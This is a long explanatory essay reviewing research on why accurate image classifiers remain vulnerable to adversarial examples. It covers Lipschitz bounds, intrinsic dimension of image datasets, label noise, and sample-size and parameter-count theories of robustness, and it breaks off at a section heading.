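# Why image classifiers that generalise well still fail close to their training images

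## What was found in 2013, and what test error and continuity each measure

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "ostrich". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations (layers). A training algorithm tunes the network's adjustable numbers (weights) until its outputs match the labels on a large collection of example pictures. Such networks label new pictures of the same kind very accurately. But for almost any picture that a network labels correctly, a computer search can find an adversarial example, a slightly altered copy that a person cannot tell from the original and that the network labels as something else. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to remove this defect without success, and they still do not agree on why it occurs in networks that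 otherwise work so well.

### The experiments

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for adversarial examples in three settings. The first was a set of small networks they trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images of 28 by 28 pixels. The second was AlexNet, an early success of deep learning, which other researchers had trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. The third was a network with about a billion weights that had learned from some 10 million unlabelled YouTube images, on top of which they trained a classifier to tell cars from everything else. Battista Biggio and co-workers independently found the same fragility as a security problem, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial that Biggio co-wrote.

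Szegedy and colleagues started with an image x that the network labels correctly, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and chose a wrong label. They wanted the smallest change r that makes the network give x + r the chosen label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss, which measures how far the output is from the chosen label. They adjusted the weighting until the label flipped. This method is approximate, so there may be a mislabelled image closer to x than the one it finds.

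It succeeded on every network and every image they tried. On AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 randomly chosen images was 0.0065. This is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, so a typical change is less than two of the 256 brightness levels a pixel value can take.

The size of a perturbation is also commonly measured in two other ways. The L2, or Euclidean, size is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, and the L-infinity size is the largest change to any one pixel value. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, and at that resolution the AlexNet distortion has an L2 size of about 2.5. The forum essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives the typical L2 distance between two ImageNet photographs as about 130, so the mislabelled copy is some fifty times closer to the original than another photograph would typically be.

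For several MNIST digit classifiers, Szegedy and colleagues measured the average distortion at which the classifier mislabelled every training image. For comparison, they added Gaussian noise (an independent random change to each pixel) to the same images.

| Classifier | Test error | Adversarial distortion giving 100% error | Error under noise of size 0.1 | Error under noise of size 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
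| Linear, weak penalty on large weights | 7.4% | 0.062 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear, extreme penalty | 20% | 0.14 | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 0% | 5% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |
| Autoencoder with a classifier on top | 1.9% | 0.086 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

For the network with two layers of 100 units, noise nearly twice as large as the adversarial distortion caused no errors, and noise five times as large caused errors on one image in twenty. In one demonstration the noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, yet half of them still got the right label. The direction of the change therefore matters much more than its size, and a random change almost never points in a damaging direction because of high-dimensional geometry. The linear classifiers in the table have no hidden layers and fail in the same way,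 so the failure does not require depth.

In the most surprising experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images, trained networks on each, and built adversarial examples from the test images against one network at a time. The smallest perturbations that fooled a network trained on the first half caused only 5.9% errors on a network of the same design trained on the second half, compared with 2.4% for noise of about the same size. Such perturbations only just cross their target's boundary, so there is little reason to expect them to cross another network's. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations to 0.1 without changing their direction, the error on the second network rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. The error was 98% on a network of a different design trained on the first half. Sharing training images evidently makes the errors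 more alike, but much of the similarity remains without it.

Szegedy and colleagues had expected the network to give the right label within some small radius of a training image, since tiny changes to a picture do not normally change what it shows. Many arguments for why learning works assume this. They wrote that the existence of adversarial examples appears to be "in contradiction with the network's ability to achieve high generalization performance". They tentatively suggested that the mislabelled images have extremely low probability, so that a test set almost never contains one, but are "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that one lies near virtually every test image. They added that they did not know how often such images occur. Their suggestion about probability holds up well, but the comparison with the rational numbers does not.

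### What test error measures

Learning theory assumes that training and test images come from the same data-generating distribution, a probability distribution over pairs of an image and its correct label. For ImageNet, it would be whatever mixture of photographers, cameras, websites and human labellers produced the collection, and nobody can write it down. Researchers have only a training sample, a finite set of n labelled images from that distribution. The sample is also called the empirical distribution, because it can be treated as a distribution that gives each training image probability 1/n and every other image zero. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes the goal as a low average loss over the data-generating distribution, and training as lowering the average loss over the sample as a substitute. Test error is the share of held-out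 images from the same distribution that the network mislabels, and it is used to check whether the substitution worked.

Test error estimates an average error weighted by the data distribution. Suppose two classifiers g and h agree on every image outside some set N, and the distribution gives N probability zero. Then g and h have the same error rate, however h labels the images in N.

N can lie very close to everything else, as an artificial example shows. Let g be a perfect classifier of photographs, and let h copy g except that it returns "ostrich" when all 150,528 stored pixel values of an image are even. In a photograph from an ordinary, slightly noisy camera, each pixel value is almost equally likely to be odd or even, so the chance that all of them are even is about one in 2 to the power of 150,528. No test set will ever contain such a photograph. Yet anyone can turn any photograph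 into one by lowering each odd value by a single brightness level, which nobody would notice. The classifier h therefore has a test error of zero for every practical purpose, but has an adversarial example within an L-infinity distance of 1/255 of every image. Real networks do not contain this rule, but the example shows that a classifier can be extremely accurate and still make an error close to every image.

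If a network makes no errors on 50,000 test images, its true error rate is probably very low. With a true error rate of p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p) to the power of 50,000, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 6 in 100,000. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate on new images from the same source is no higher than that. This bound doesn't apply to images that the source never produces, and it still allows a small set of errors anywhere among the images that the source does produce.

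Robust accuracy measures behaviour around an image. It is the share of test images that the network labels correctly under every perturbation up to a stated size. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, this is a much stronger requirement than test accuracy, because it covers a continuum of points around each image, many of which may not be natural images. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report on a standard network for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour pictures in ten classes. The network labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but its robust accuracy at an L-infinity size of 8/255 is 0%. Attacks normally give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a failed search does not prove that no error exists. The 0% figure is exact, however, because an image is removed from the count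 only when an attack succeeds.

### What continuity guarantees

The standard networks that Szegedy and colleagues studied learn functions that are continuous in the mathematical sense, although the researchers described the functions deep networks learn as "fairly discontinuous to a significant extent".

A classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. Brau and colleagues explain that the scores are a continuous function of the pixel values, and that the label changes only where one score overtakes another. These points make up the decision boundary, where the label has to jump because there is nothing between "cat" and "dog".

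When the network labels an image correctly, the margin m is the gap between the correct label's score and the next highest score. If m is positive, continuity means that every score changes by less than m/2 within some distance of the image. The correct label's lead over any other label then shrinks by less than m, so its score remains the highest. Every correctly labelled image with a positive margin therefore sits inside a ball of correctly labelled images.

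This rules out the comparison with the rational numbers. A set is dense if every ball around every point, however small, contains a member of the set. The rational numbers are dense on the number line, although their total length is zero. Mislabelled images cannot be dense around an image that is correctly labelled with a positive margin, because all images in some ball around it are also labelled correctly. By the same argument, an adversarial example whose wrong label wins by a positive margin has a ball of wrongly labelled images around it, so these errors fill regions with nonzero volume.

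An experiment in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) supports this. It moved an image of a handwritten 4 step by step along a single damaging direction and recorded all ten class scores. The scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels held over long stretches. The paper explicitly rejects the earlier view, from a 2013 paper that Szegedy also co-wrote, that errors lie in fine pockets scattered like the rational numbers.

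None of this rules out the more modest claim that there is an error near virtually every test image. Errors can be close to every image without being dense, just as every address in a city may be within a few hundred metres of a bus stop while most have none within a metre. For images, the distance to the nearest error is what matters, and continuity alone does not determine it.

### Lipschitz constants and margins

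The Lipschitz constant does. For a score function F it is the smallest number L such that, for any two images x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where the double bars stand for L2 length. In words, L is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. A small L means a smooth function. A continuous function can have an enormous L, as a very steep ramp does. A local Lipschitz constant is the same ratio restricted to a neighbourhood of one image.

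The margin m and the Lipschitz constant L together give a guaranteed radius. If a perturbation can change the vector of scores by at most L times the perturbation's L2 length, it can shrink the gap between two scores by at most √2 times that amount. The extreme case is one score falling while the other rises equally. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) states the resulting guarantee as a proposition: no perturbation with an L2 length below m / (√2 · L) can change the label. This radius can be small even when the margin is large, if L is large too.

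Szegedy and colleagues tried to explain their findings in this way. For each layer of AlexNet, they computed an upper bound on how much the layer can lengthen a change that passes through it. The bounds are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. Since each layer acts on the output of the one before, the product of these bounds, about 793,000, is an upper bound for all eight layers together. With a margin of 10, chosen only for illustration, the guaranteed radius would be roughly 0.000009, whereas the search found errors at a distance of about 2.5.

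The figure of 793,000 is only an upper bound on how unstable AlexNet is. Szegedy and colleagues warned that large bounds do not imply that adversarial examples exist, although small bounds would rule them out. To reach the upper bound, a change to the image would have to leave each layer pointing exactly in the direction that the next layer stretches most. In practice these directions do not line up, and the operations between layers that set negative values to zero also remove part of the change.

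The product bound can be far larger than the true constant. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, and so intractable in general, even for networks with two layers. They also trained small networks with only two inputs, where a fine grid of points gives a good approximation. For one with ten layers, the product bound was 19,248 and the grid estimate was 17.1. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the product bound for ResNet50, a 50-layer ImageNet network, with the steepest slope they could find at a large subset of its training images. The bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger. They then searched for steeper slopes in ResNet18, a smaller related network, by blending the images where the slope was already highest. The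 slopes less than doubled, so the measured slope is a much better guide than the product bound.

*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports measurements of AlexNet's convolutional layers, taken from a copy with different weights. It gives a product bound of about 2,510 and local Lipschitz constants between 0.2 and 1.6 at 500 ImageNet images. Across a million random pairs of photographs, the largest ratio of output change to input change was 0.007. The output can therefore be about two hundred times steeper in the steepest direction at a single image than between any of those pairs. On 50 images, moving along the steepest direction changed the label after a relative change to the image of around one per cent.

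A network can therefore have errors close to an image without having a very large Lipschitz constant. For the illustrative margin of 10 to disappear over a distance of 2.5, the gap between two scores has to shrink at a rate of 4 per unit of distance, which a Lipschitz constant of about 3 allows. The disagreement among researchers is best understood as being about why the ratio of margin to slope, in the worst direction, is so small compared with the distances between real photographs.

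Accuracy and fragility do not contradict each other, but that does not explain the fragility. Ten million images are a very thin sample of a space with 150,528 dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for errors but does not determine where they fall. Overfitting, in which each network learns accidental quirks of its own training sample, does not easily explain why different networks make the same errors. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares this to two hastily written programs, which are unlikely to contain the same bug. Yet when Goodfellow and colleagues gave a simple linear classifier the adversarial examples they had built against a deep network, the two chose the same wrong label for 84.6% of the digits that both misclassified. An explanation must therefore cover both why ordinary training leaves errors so near to almost every image and why networks that have no training images in common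 share so many of them.

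## The view that ten million images are too few

One explanation of the fragility is that even very large training sets leave most of image space empty, so they cannot determine what a classifier does close to each photograph. Suppose that images vary along d independent directions, and divide the range of each direction in two. This makes 2^d cells, and n training images can occupy at most n of them. Ten million lies between 2^23 and 2^24, so ten million images can occupy every cell only if there are at most 23 directions. Even with 23 directions, images placed at random would leave about 30% of the 8.4 million cells empty. With 40 directions there are about 1.1 trillion cells, and the images occupy at most one in 110,000. With a direction for each of 150,528 pixel values, the number of cells has more than 45,000 digits.

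These cells are also very coarse, since two images in the same cell can differ by half the range in every direction. If we cut each range into ten parts instead of two, ten million images are enough for only seven directions.

The same growth appears in approximation theory. Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2018), in *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence*, point out that approximating an arbitrary function with Lipschitz constant L to within an error ε takes on the order of (L/ε)^d points. For ImageNet, they call the result "a super-astronomical number". Yet networks trained on about a million photographs label new ones well. Bortolussi and Sanguinetti conclude that natural images must be concentrated in a small part of image space with far fewer dimensions.

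### How many directions images vary in

The intrinsic dimension of a set of images is the number of independent ways in which they vary locally. Researchers estimate it from distances between neighbours. Doubling the radius around a point takes in about four times as many points on a flat sheet, eight times as many in a solid, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. The 20th nearest neighbour of a point is therefore typically about 1.41 times as far away as the 10th on a sheet, but only about 1.02 times as far in 40 dimensions.

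Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, turned these ratios into an estimate with a standard formula. Let T_j(x) be the L2 distance from image x to its j-th nearest neighbour. The estimated dimension is then

d = [ average over images x and over j = 1, …, k − 1 of log( T_k(x) / T_j(x) ) ]^(−1).

When the neighbours all lie at nearly the same distance, the logarithms are small and the estimate is high. The estimate also depends somewhat on k, the number of neighbours.

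| Dataset | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| MS-COCO (photographs of everyday scenes) | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

Nobody knows the true dimension of ImageNet, so Pope and colleagues checked the formula on artificial pictures of basenji dogs. They made these with an image generator that takes 128 numbers as input, and held all but ten at zero. The pictures could therefore vary in at most ten independent ways, and the estimates settled around ten. Another method, TwoNN, uses only the distances to the two nearest neighbours. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) prefers the formula above for image data because Pope and colleagues found it more reliable.

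Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, reached a similar figure for CIFAR-10 by a different method. They measured how quickly the distance to the nearest training image shrinks as the number of images, n, grows. In d dimensions, this distance should shrink roughly in proportion to n^(−1/d), and their measurements fitted a dimension of about 28. At that rate, doubling the number of images brings the nearest one only 2.4% closer. They calculate that bringing it to an L2 distance of about 1 would take at least 10^31 images.

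An estimate of about 40 for ImageNet is therefore reasonable, but it describes how photographs vary at the scale of the gaps between them. In a sparse sample, even the nearest neighbours are much farther apart than the distance an adversarial perturbation moves an image, so the number could be different at that smaller scale.

Pope and colleagues also tested whether the number of training images a network needs depends on the images' resolution or on how many free numbers are used to generate them. They generated pictures of basenjis and beagles with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free numbers, all at 32 by 32 pixels, and trained networks to tell the breeds apart. With more free numbers, the networks needed more training images to reach the same test error. When the researchers kept 128 free numbers and varied the resolution from 16 by 16 to 256 by 256 pixels, the number of training images needed hardly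 changed. Real datasets showed the same pattern less clearly.

However, a low intrinsic dimension does not fully explain why networks generalise. In *"Optimal" Nonparametric Regression on Low Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues compare the error rate based on the ambient dimension (the number of pixel values) with the rate based on the intrinsic dimension. If the function to be learned has smoothness s (roughly, the number of times it can be differentiated), the squared error falls in proportion to n^(−2s/(2s+d)), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training images and d is the dimension. For ten million images and s = 1, this factor is 0.9998 when d is 150,528 and 0.46 when d is 40, so a problem that is hopeless in the ambient dimension is still very hard in the intrinsic one. The factor becomes small only if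 the function is far smoother. With s = 20 and d = 40, it is about 0.0003.

Most test photographs thus fall in cells that contain no training image, yet networks label most of them correctly. The networks must be using structure that carries over from one cell to another, such as an ear looking much the same on any background. An empty cell therefore does not by itself cause errors. The count shows only that the training sample permits many different functions in the empty cells, some smooth and some not, and these functions may have similar test error.

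### Accurate functions with spikes

Consider two classes, 0 and 1, and let g be a good predictor whose score g(x) is above 1/2 for class 1. Now add a narrow bump at each training image x_i, just high enough to match its label y_i:

h(x) = g(x) + Σ (y_i − g(x_i)) · max(0, 1 − ‖x − x_i‖ / r).

If the bumps do not overlap, h fits every training label exactly, including any wrong ones. Outside the bumps it equals g, so the two can disagree only on images within distance r of a training image. Let p be the largest probability that any ball of radius r contains. Then

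test error of h ≤ test error of g + n · p.

In high dimensions, even broad bumps add almost nothing to the test error. If images are spread evenly over a 40-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and distance is L-infinity, p is at most (2r)^40. Ten million bumps of radius 0.1, each a fifth as wide as the cube, then add less than 10^(−20) to the test error. On a line, ten million bumps would each have to be narrower than a billionth of the line's length to add less than 1%.

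Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, proved that some practical learning rules behave like this. One rule averages the labels of the k nearest training images, with weights that grow without limit as the distance to a training image approaches zero. It fits every training label, but its error still falls at the best rate any method can achieve under standard assumptions. Another rule divides the space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions and their equivalents in higher ones) with training images at the corners, and draws a flat surface between the corner values. If one corner of a d-dimensional simplex has a wrong label, the flat surface spreads the mistake over only 1/2^d of the simplex, whereas copying the nearest corner's label spreads it over about 1/d. In 40 dimensions, 1/2^d is about one part in a trillion.

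When the dimension stays fixed as the sample grows, a function needs steep slopes to fit noisy examples and still predict well. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) proves that, when the task is to predict a number, a function that overfits the noise with only moderate derivatives keeps some error however large the sample. The proof covers very wide networks of a standard type, in the limit where theory can describe their training. The researchers then added a small, rapid sine wave to the response of each unit in an ordinary network. The modified network fitted noisy two-dimensional data through tiny spikes and still predicted well. When they moved its trained weights into a network without the sine wave, the smooth part of the function remained.

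The spikes can harm robustness only where a training label is wrong. There, the classifier makes errors throughout the spike, which may lie close to correctly labelled images.

### Spikes from wrong labels

Belkin and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples could come from fitting wrong labels. Their argument assumes that every image has some chance of being mislabelled, and that a learning rule fits all the labels while its error approaches the lowest possible. The set of possible images can be covered with finitely many small balls. As the sample grows, each ball eventually contains a mislabelled training image, and the classifier reproduces the wrong label. Errors then lie within a small distance of every image, although their total probability tends to zero. This makes the comparison with the rational numbers precise, but only in the limit of infinitely many images. *Fit without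 fear* (2021), a review, compares the errors to raisins that random changes miss but a directed search finds easily.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, calculated how large the sample must be for any data distribution. Let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover all possible images, and let η be the share of wrong labels. Once the sample exceeds about 8N/η times a logarithmic factor, at least a quarter of all images have an error within distance ρ, for any classifier that fits the labels. But N grows exponentially with dimension. For MNIST and an L-infinity perturbation of 0.2, the sample would need roughly 10^784 images.

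The bound cannot be improved much without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal constructed a distribution on a high-dimensional sphere where some classifier fits 1.01^d noisy examples and is still robust at nearly every point. So spikes do little harm to test error because the space around them is so empty, and for the same reason they are far from most test images. The counting argument is therefore evidence against wrong labels as a complete explanation, at least if each wrong label affects only a small neighbourhood.

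The effect reaches much further in trained networks. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) made 4,000 noisy copies of one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, and gave some of the copies the wrong label. They trained a network until it fitted every label, then attacked it with L-infinity perturbations of 64/255. With the noisiest copies, test error stayed close to zero over a range of mislabelling rates while the error under attack rose sharply. In the network's last hidden layer, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images of the opposite class. There were far fewer adversarial examples earlier in training, before the network had fitted the wrong labels. On the full MNIST collection, random labels also raised the error under attack much faster than the ordinary test error.

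Sanyal and colleagues also found wrong labels in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets. But they report that removing noisy labels is not enough to make networks robust, and that networks are much more fragile than fitted noise alone can explain. Paleka and Sanyal add that human labellers' mistakes do less damage than the same number of random ones. The two halves of a training set also contain different mislabelled images, so the spikes around those images should differ. Yet the networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on separate halves of MNIST shared many errors. Wrong labels are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of fragility, though they make it worse.

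### The No Free Robustness theorem

Prach and Lampert give a stronger version of the claim that there are too few images, and it needs no wrong labels. They prove that for any sample size n there is a family of two-class problems with the following properties:

1. For every problem in the family, some classifier has 100% robust accuracy.
2. One simple learning method has 100% ordinary test accuracy on every problem.
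3. Every learning method has a robust accuracy below 51% on average over the problems, when 50% is chance.

Each problem has d features, where d is log₂ n rounded up, plus 7. The first d − 1 are strong, and each takes the value +1 or −1 at random. A rule φ assigns a label, +1 or −1, to every possible pattern of strong features. The last feature is faint and equals the label multiplied by a small number δ. Each possible rule φ defines one problem, and the theorem averages over all these problems with equal weight.

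For the first property, a classifier can take the sign of each strong feature and look up the resulting pattern in φ. This always gives the right label, and no L2 perturbation smaller than 1 can change any of the signs. For the second, a classifier can return the sign of the faint feature without any training.

The third property follows from a single attack, which sets the faint feature to zero. This is an L2 perturbation of size δ, and δ can be as small as we like. The classifier now has only the strong features to go on. If their pattern occurred in the training sample, suppose generously that it returns the right label. If the pattern did not occur, the training labels carry no information about it, because φ assigns each pattern its label independently. Any answer is then wrong with probability 1/2. There are 2^(d−1) patterns and the sample contains at most n of them, so a new image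 has a pattern from the sample with probability at most n/2^(d−1). The average error under attack is therefore at least

½ · (1 − n/2^(d−1)) = ½ − n/2^d.

For ten million images, log₂ n is about 23.3, so the number of features is d = 24 + 7 = 31, which is below the estimated intrinsic dimension of ImageNet. Thirty of the features are strong, and they form about 1.07 billion patterns, of which the sample contains at most 0.93%. The average error under attack is therefore at least 49.5%, so robust accuracy is at most about 50.5%. The proof places no limit on the training method or the size of the network, so improving the method or enlarging the network cannot help.

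Prach and Lampert also show that, under mild conditions, exponentially many images are enough. Suppose all images lie in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and some classifier is robust to L-infinity perturbations of size δ. Two images of different classes must then be at least 2δ apart. Divide the cube into boxes with sides of length at most δ, using 1/δ boxes per side, rounded up. With 37 times as many training images as boxes, a new image shares its box with a training image at least 99% of the time, on average. That training image is within δ of the new image, so it has the same label. After the new image is perturbed by up to δ/2, the training image is at most 3δ/2 away, and no image of another class is closer than that. Copying the label of the nearest training image therefore gives an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at size δ/2.

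The required number of images is 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d, where the brackets mean rounding up. For δ = 1/2, the boxes are the 2^d cells of the opening count, and d = 40 requires about 40 trillion images. For δ = 1/10, the same number of dimensions requires about 4 × 10^41 images.

### A milder gap in a Gaussian model

The gap between accurate and robust learning need not be exponential. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes that form round clouds of points in d dimensions, centred at θ and −θ. The vector θ has length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. Each coordinate carries Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of up to c · d^(1/4), where c is a small constant, so in high dimensions a single coordinate can be mostly noise.

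One labelled example is nevertheless enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. A classifier can multiply the example by its label of +1 or −1, use the result as weights, and classify a new point by the sign of the weighted sum of that point's coordinates. The signal contributes about d to this sum, while the noise largely cancels across coordinates and contributes only about c²d.

An L-infinity attack of size ε moves every coordinate against the sign of its weight, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. They lower the classifier's weighted sum by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Since the weights are mostly noise of size σ, this is about ε · σ · d, which overwhelms the signal once ε is well above 1/σ. Averaging n labelled examples cuts the noise in the weights to σ/√n, so the classifier becomes robust when n reaches about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d.

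Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other method can do much better. Given the training sample, the best guess for the centre of the positive class is some vector z, and for the negative class it is −z. If no entry of z is larger than ε, an attacker can subtract z from every positive point and add it to every negative one. Given only the sample, the two classes then have the same distribution, so every classifier errs half the time on average. With few examples the entries of z are small, and the attack works. Robust learning therefore needs at least ε²√d/log d examples, up to a constant. The same shift fools every method trained on that sample, so this is a simple case of different classifiers sharing errors.

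For an image with 150,528 values, √d is about 388. Collecting a few hundred times more data would be expensive but possible, unlike collecting the quantities in Prach and Lampert's theorem. Some distributions don't require even this much extra data. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1, as in a purely black and white picture. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values removes any L-infinity perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues added a similar thresholding step to networks for MNIST, whose digits are almost black and white, and the networks needed far fewer images to become robust. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

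They also trained networks on samples of different sizes. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, robust accuracy kept improving with more training images well after ordinary accuracy had levelled off. On CIFAR-10 they used adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered images that an attack produces during training. The network's robust accuracy was almost perfect on the training images but only 47% on test images, where its ordinary accuracy was about 87%.

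### Prach and Lampert's experiments on real images

Prach and Lampert tested how much sample size matters, using networks whose layers all have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. For such a network, the guaranteed L2 radius around an image is its margin divided by √2. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly with a guaranteed radius above ε, and it is a lower bound on robust accuracy. They set ε at 36/255, or about 0.14. A change of this size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by less than one brightness level.

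They trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes through the smaller subsets to keep the amount of computation the same. Each doubling of the sample raised certified accuracy by about five percentage points, to around 62% for all 50,000 images. Results on MNIST and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, followed the same kind of curve, which starts near chance and flattens towards 100%. More computation on a fixed sample helped much less, and the gains shrank. After long training, convolutional networks did about as well as plain fully connected ones, although their design suits images and gives them a great advantage in ordinary classification.

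Prach and Lampert then ruled out two other explanations. The networks were not too small for the sample, because they could fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly, and one did so almost perfectly even for perturbations of size 1. The restricted layers do not in themselves prevent generalisation either, because a single design reached either 93.2% ordinary accuracy with no certified accuracy, or 76.8% ordinary accuracy with 61.7% certified accuracy, depending only on the loss function.

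In another experiment, Prach and Lampert looked for faint features like the one in the theorem. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most and ranks them by how much of the variance each accounts for. They kept only some of the 3,072 directions of CIFAR-10 and trained a standard and a robust network on what was left.

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Standard network, test accuracy | Robust network, certified accuracy on training images | Robust network, certified accuracy on test images |
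|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |
| 1 to 512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 1 to 16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 513 to 3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1 to 16 and 513 to 3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |

The 2,560 faintest directions hold only 2% of the variance, yet a standard network using only these labels 85% of test images correctly. With only the faintest 1,024, which hold 0.02% of the variance, it still labels 39% correctly, where chance is 10%. These directions are useless to the robust network because a perturbation of the permitted size can swamp them. The last row of the table comes closest to the theorem. Using the 16 strongest directions, the robust network can fit many training images but generalises poorly to new ones, while the faint directions generalise well but are easy to erase.

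The full dataset is less extreme than the data in the last row, which lack directions 17 to 512. Restoring those directions and removing the faint ones raises certified accuracy from 35% to 61%. CIFAR-10 therefore contains fairly strong features that follow a learnable rule, and the theorem's problems do not. The experiment shows that networks can use the faint directions, but not that they do so when stronger ones are available. Other researchers have proposed faint features as a general explanation of adversarial examples.

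### Whether real images resemble the worst case

The obvious objection to the theorem is that it averages over all possible rules, almost all of which are so irregular that the only way to describe one is to list the label of every pattern. Real labels are more regular. A photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog if the background changes, and the same shapes identify dogs in millions of pictures. If the strong features of photographs were tied to their labels arbitrarily, the robust networks could not have reached 62% on new images. Human vision is further evidence against the worst case. Prach and Lampert cite it as proof that an accurate and robust classifier exists, and people also acquired it without 10^31 labelled photographs.

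The measured effect of sample size is also much milder than the theorem would allow. If certified accuracy kept rising by five points with each doubling of the training set, it would go from 62% to the standard network's 94% after about six and a half doublings, at about four million images. This estimate is optimistic because the curve flattens. With about a million artificial images added, the best network that Prach and Lampert cite reached 78.1%, compared with the roughly 84% that a constant gain per doubling would give. All these figures are for a very small perturbation.

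Another possibility is that the images contain enough information but no feasible computation can extract it. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018) describes a task for which a highly robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm can find it, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. Prach and Lampert found that extra computation helps less than extra data, which is slight evidence against this possibility for CIFAR-10, but they varied only the length of training and not the kind of algorithm.

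The experiments support a moderate version of the view. With current methods, robustness requires more images than accuracy does, and adding images reliably helps. The experiments don't show that 50,000 images, or ten million, contain too little information. A proof of that would have to cover every learning method, as the theorem does for arbitrary rules, and the experiments cover only a few kinds of network. Convolutional design is an assumption about pictures that greatly reduces the number of images needed for ordinary accuracy, but it did almost nothing for certified accuracy. Some other assumption might greatly reduce the number needed for robustness.

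## The view that networks have too few parameters to fit smoothly

Even if a training set contains enough information for a smooth classifier, the network may be too small to represent one, and on this view that is why it fails close to its training images. Solving n equations usually takes only n unknowns, so a network with about as many parameters (adjustable weights) as training images can generally match every label. Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that matching noisy labels smoothly takes about d times as many parameters, where d is the dimension of the data.

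### The law of robustness

Suppose each image x has a label y between −1 and 1 that the image does not completely determine. The noise level σ² is the variance of the label given the image, averaged over images. No function can have a mean squared error below σ² on new images. A function can get below σ² on its training images only by fitting the noise as well as the pattern.

Let f be any function that a network with p parameters can compute, and suppose that its mean squared error on n training images is at most σ² − ε. With high probability over the choice of training images, its Lipschitz constant L then satisfies

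L ≥ C · (ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

where C stands for a constant and some logarithmic factors. Distances here are L2 distances, in units that give a typical image a length of about 1 and put two typical images about 1.4 apart.

The result rests on three assumptions. The noise level must be above zero. The network's output must change only slightly when its parameters change slightly, and no parameter may be astronomically large. (Without a limit on size, a single parameter could serve as an index into a list of all smooth functions, and counting parameters would mean nothing.) Finally, the images must come from a distribution with isoperimetry, or from a mixture of a limited number of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that any set of non-negligible probability lies close to almost all the rest. Gaussian clouds and the uniform distribution on a high-dimensional sphere have this property. Under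 such a distribution, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere:

P( |f(x) − mean of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp( −d t² / (2cL²) ),

where c is a constant of the distribution, equal to 1 for a Gaussian cloud.

### Why a small network cannot fit noise smoothly

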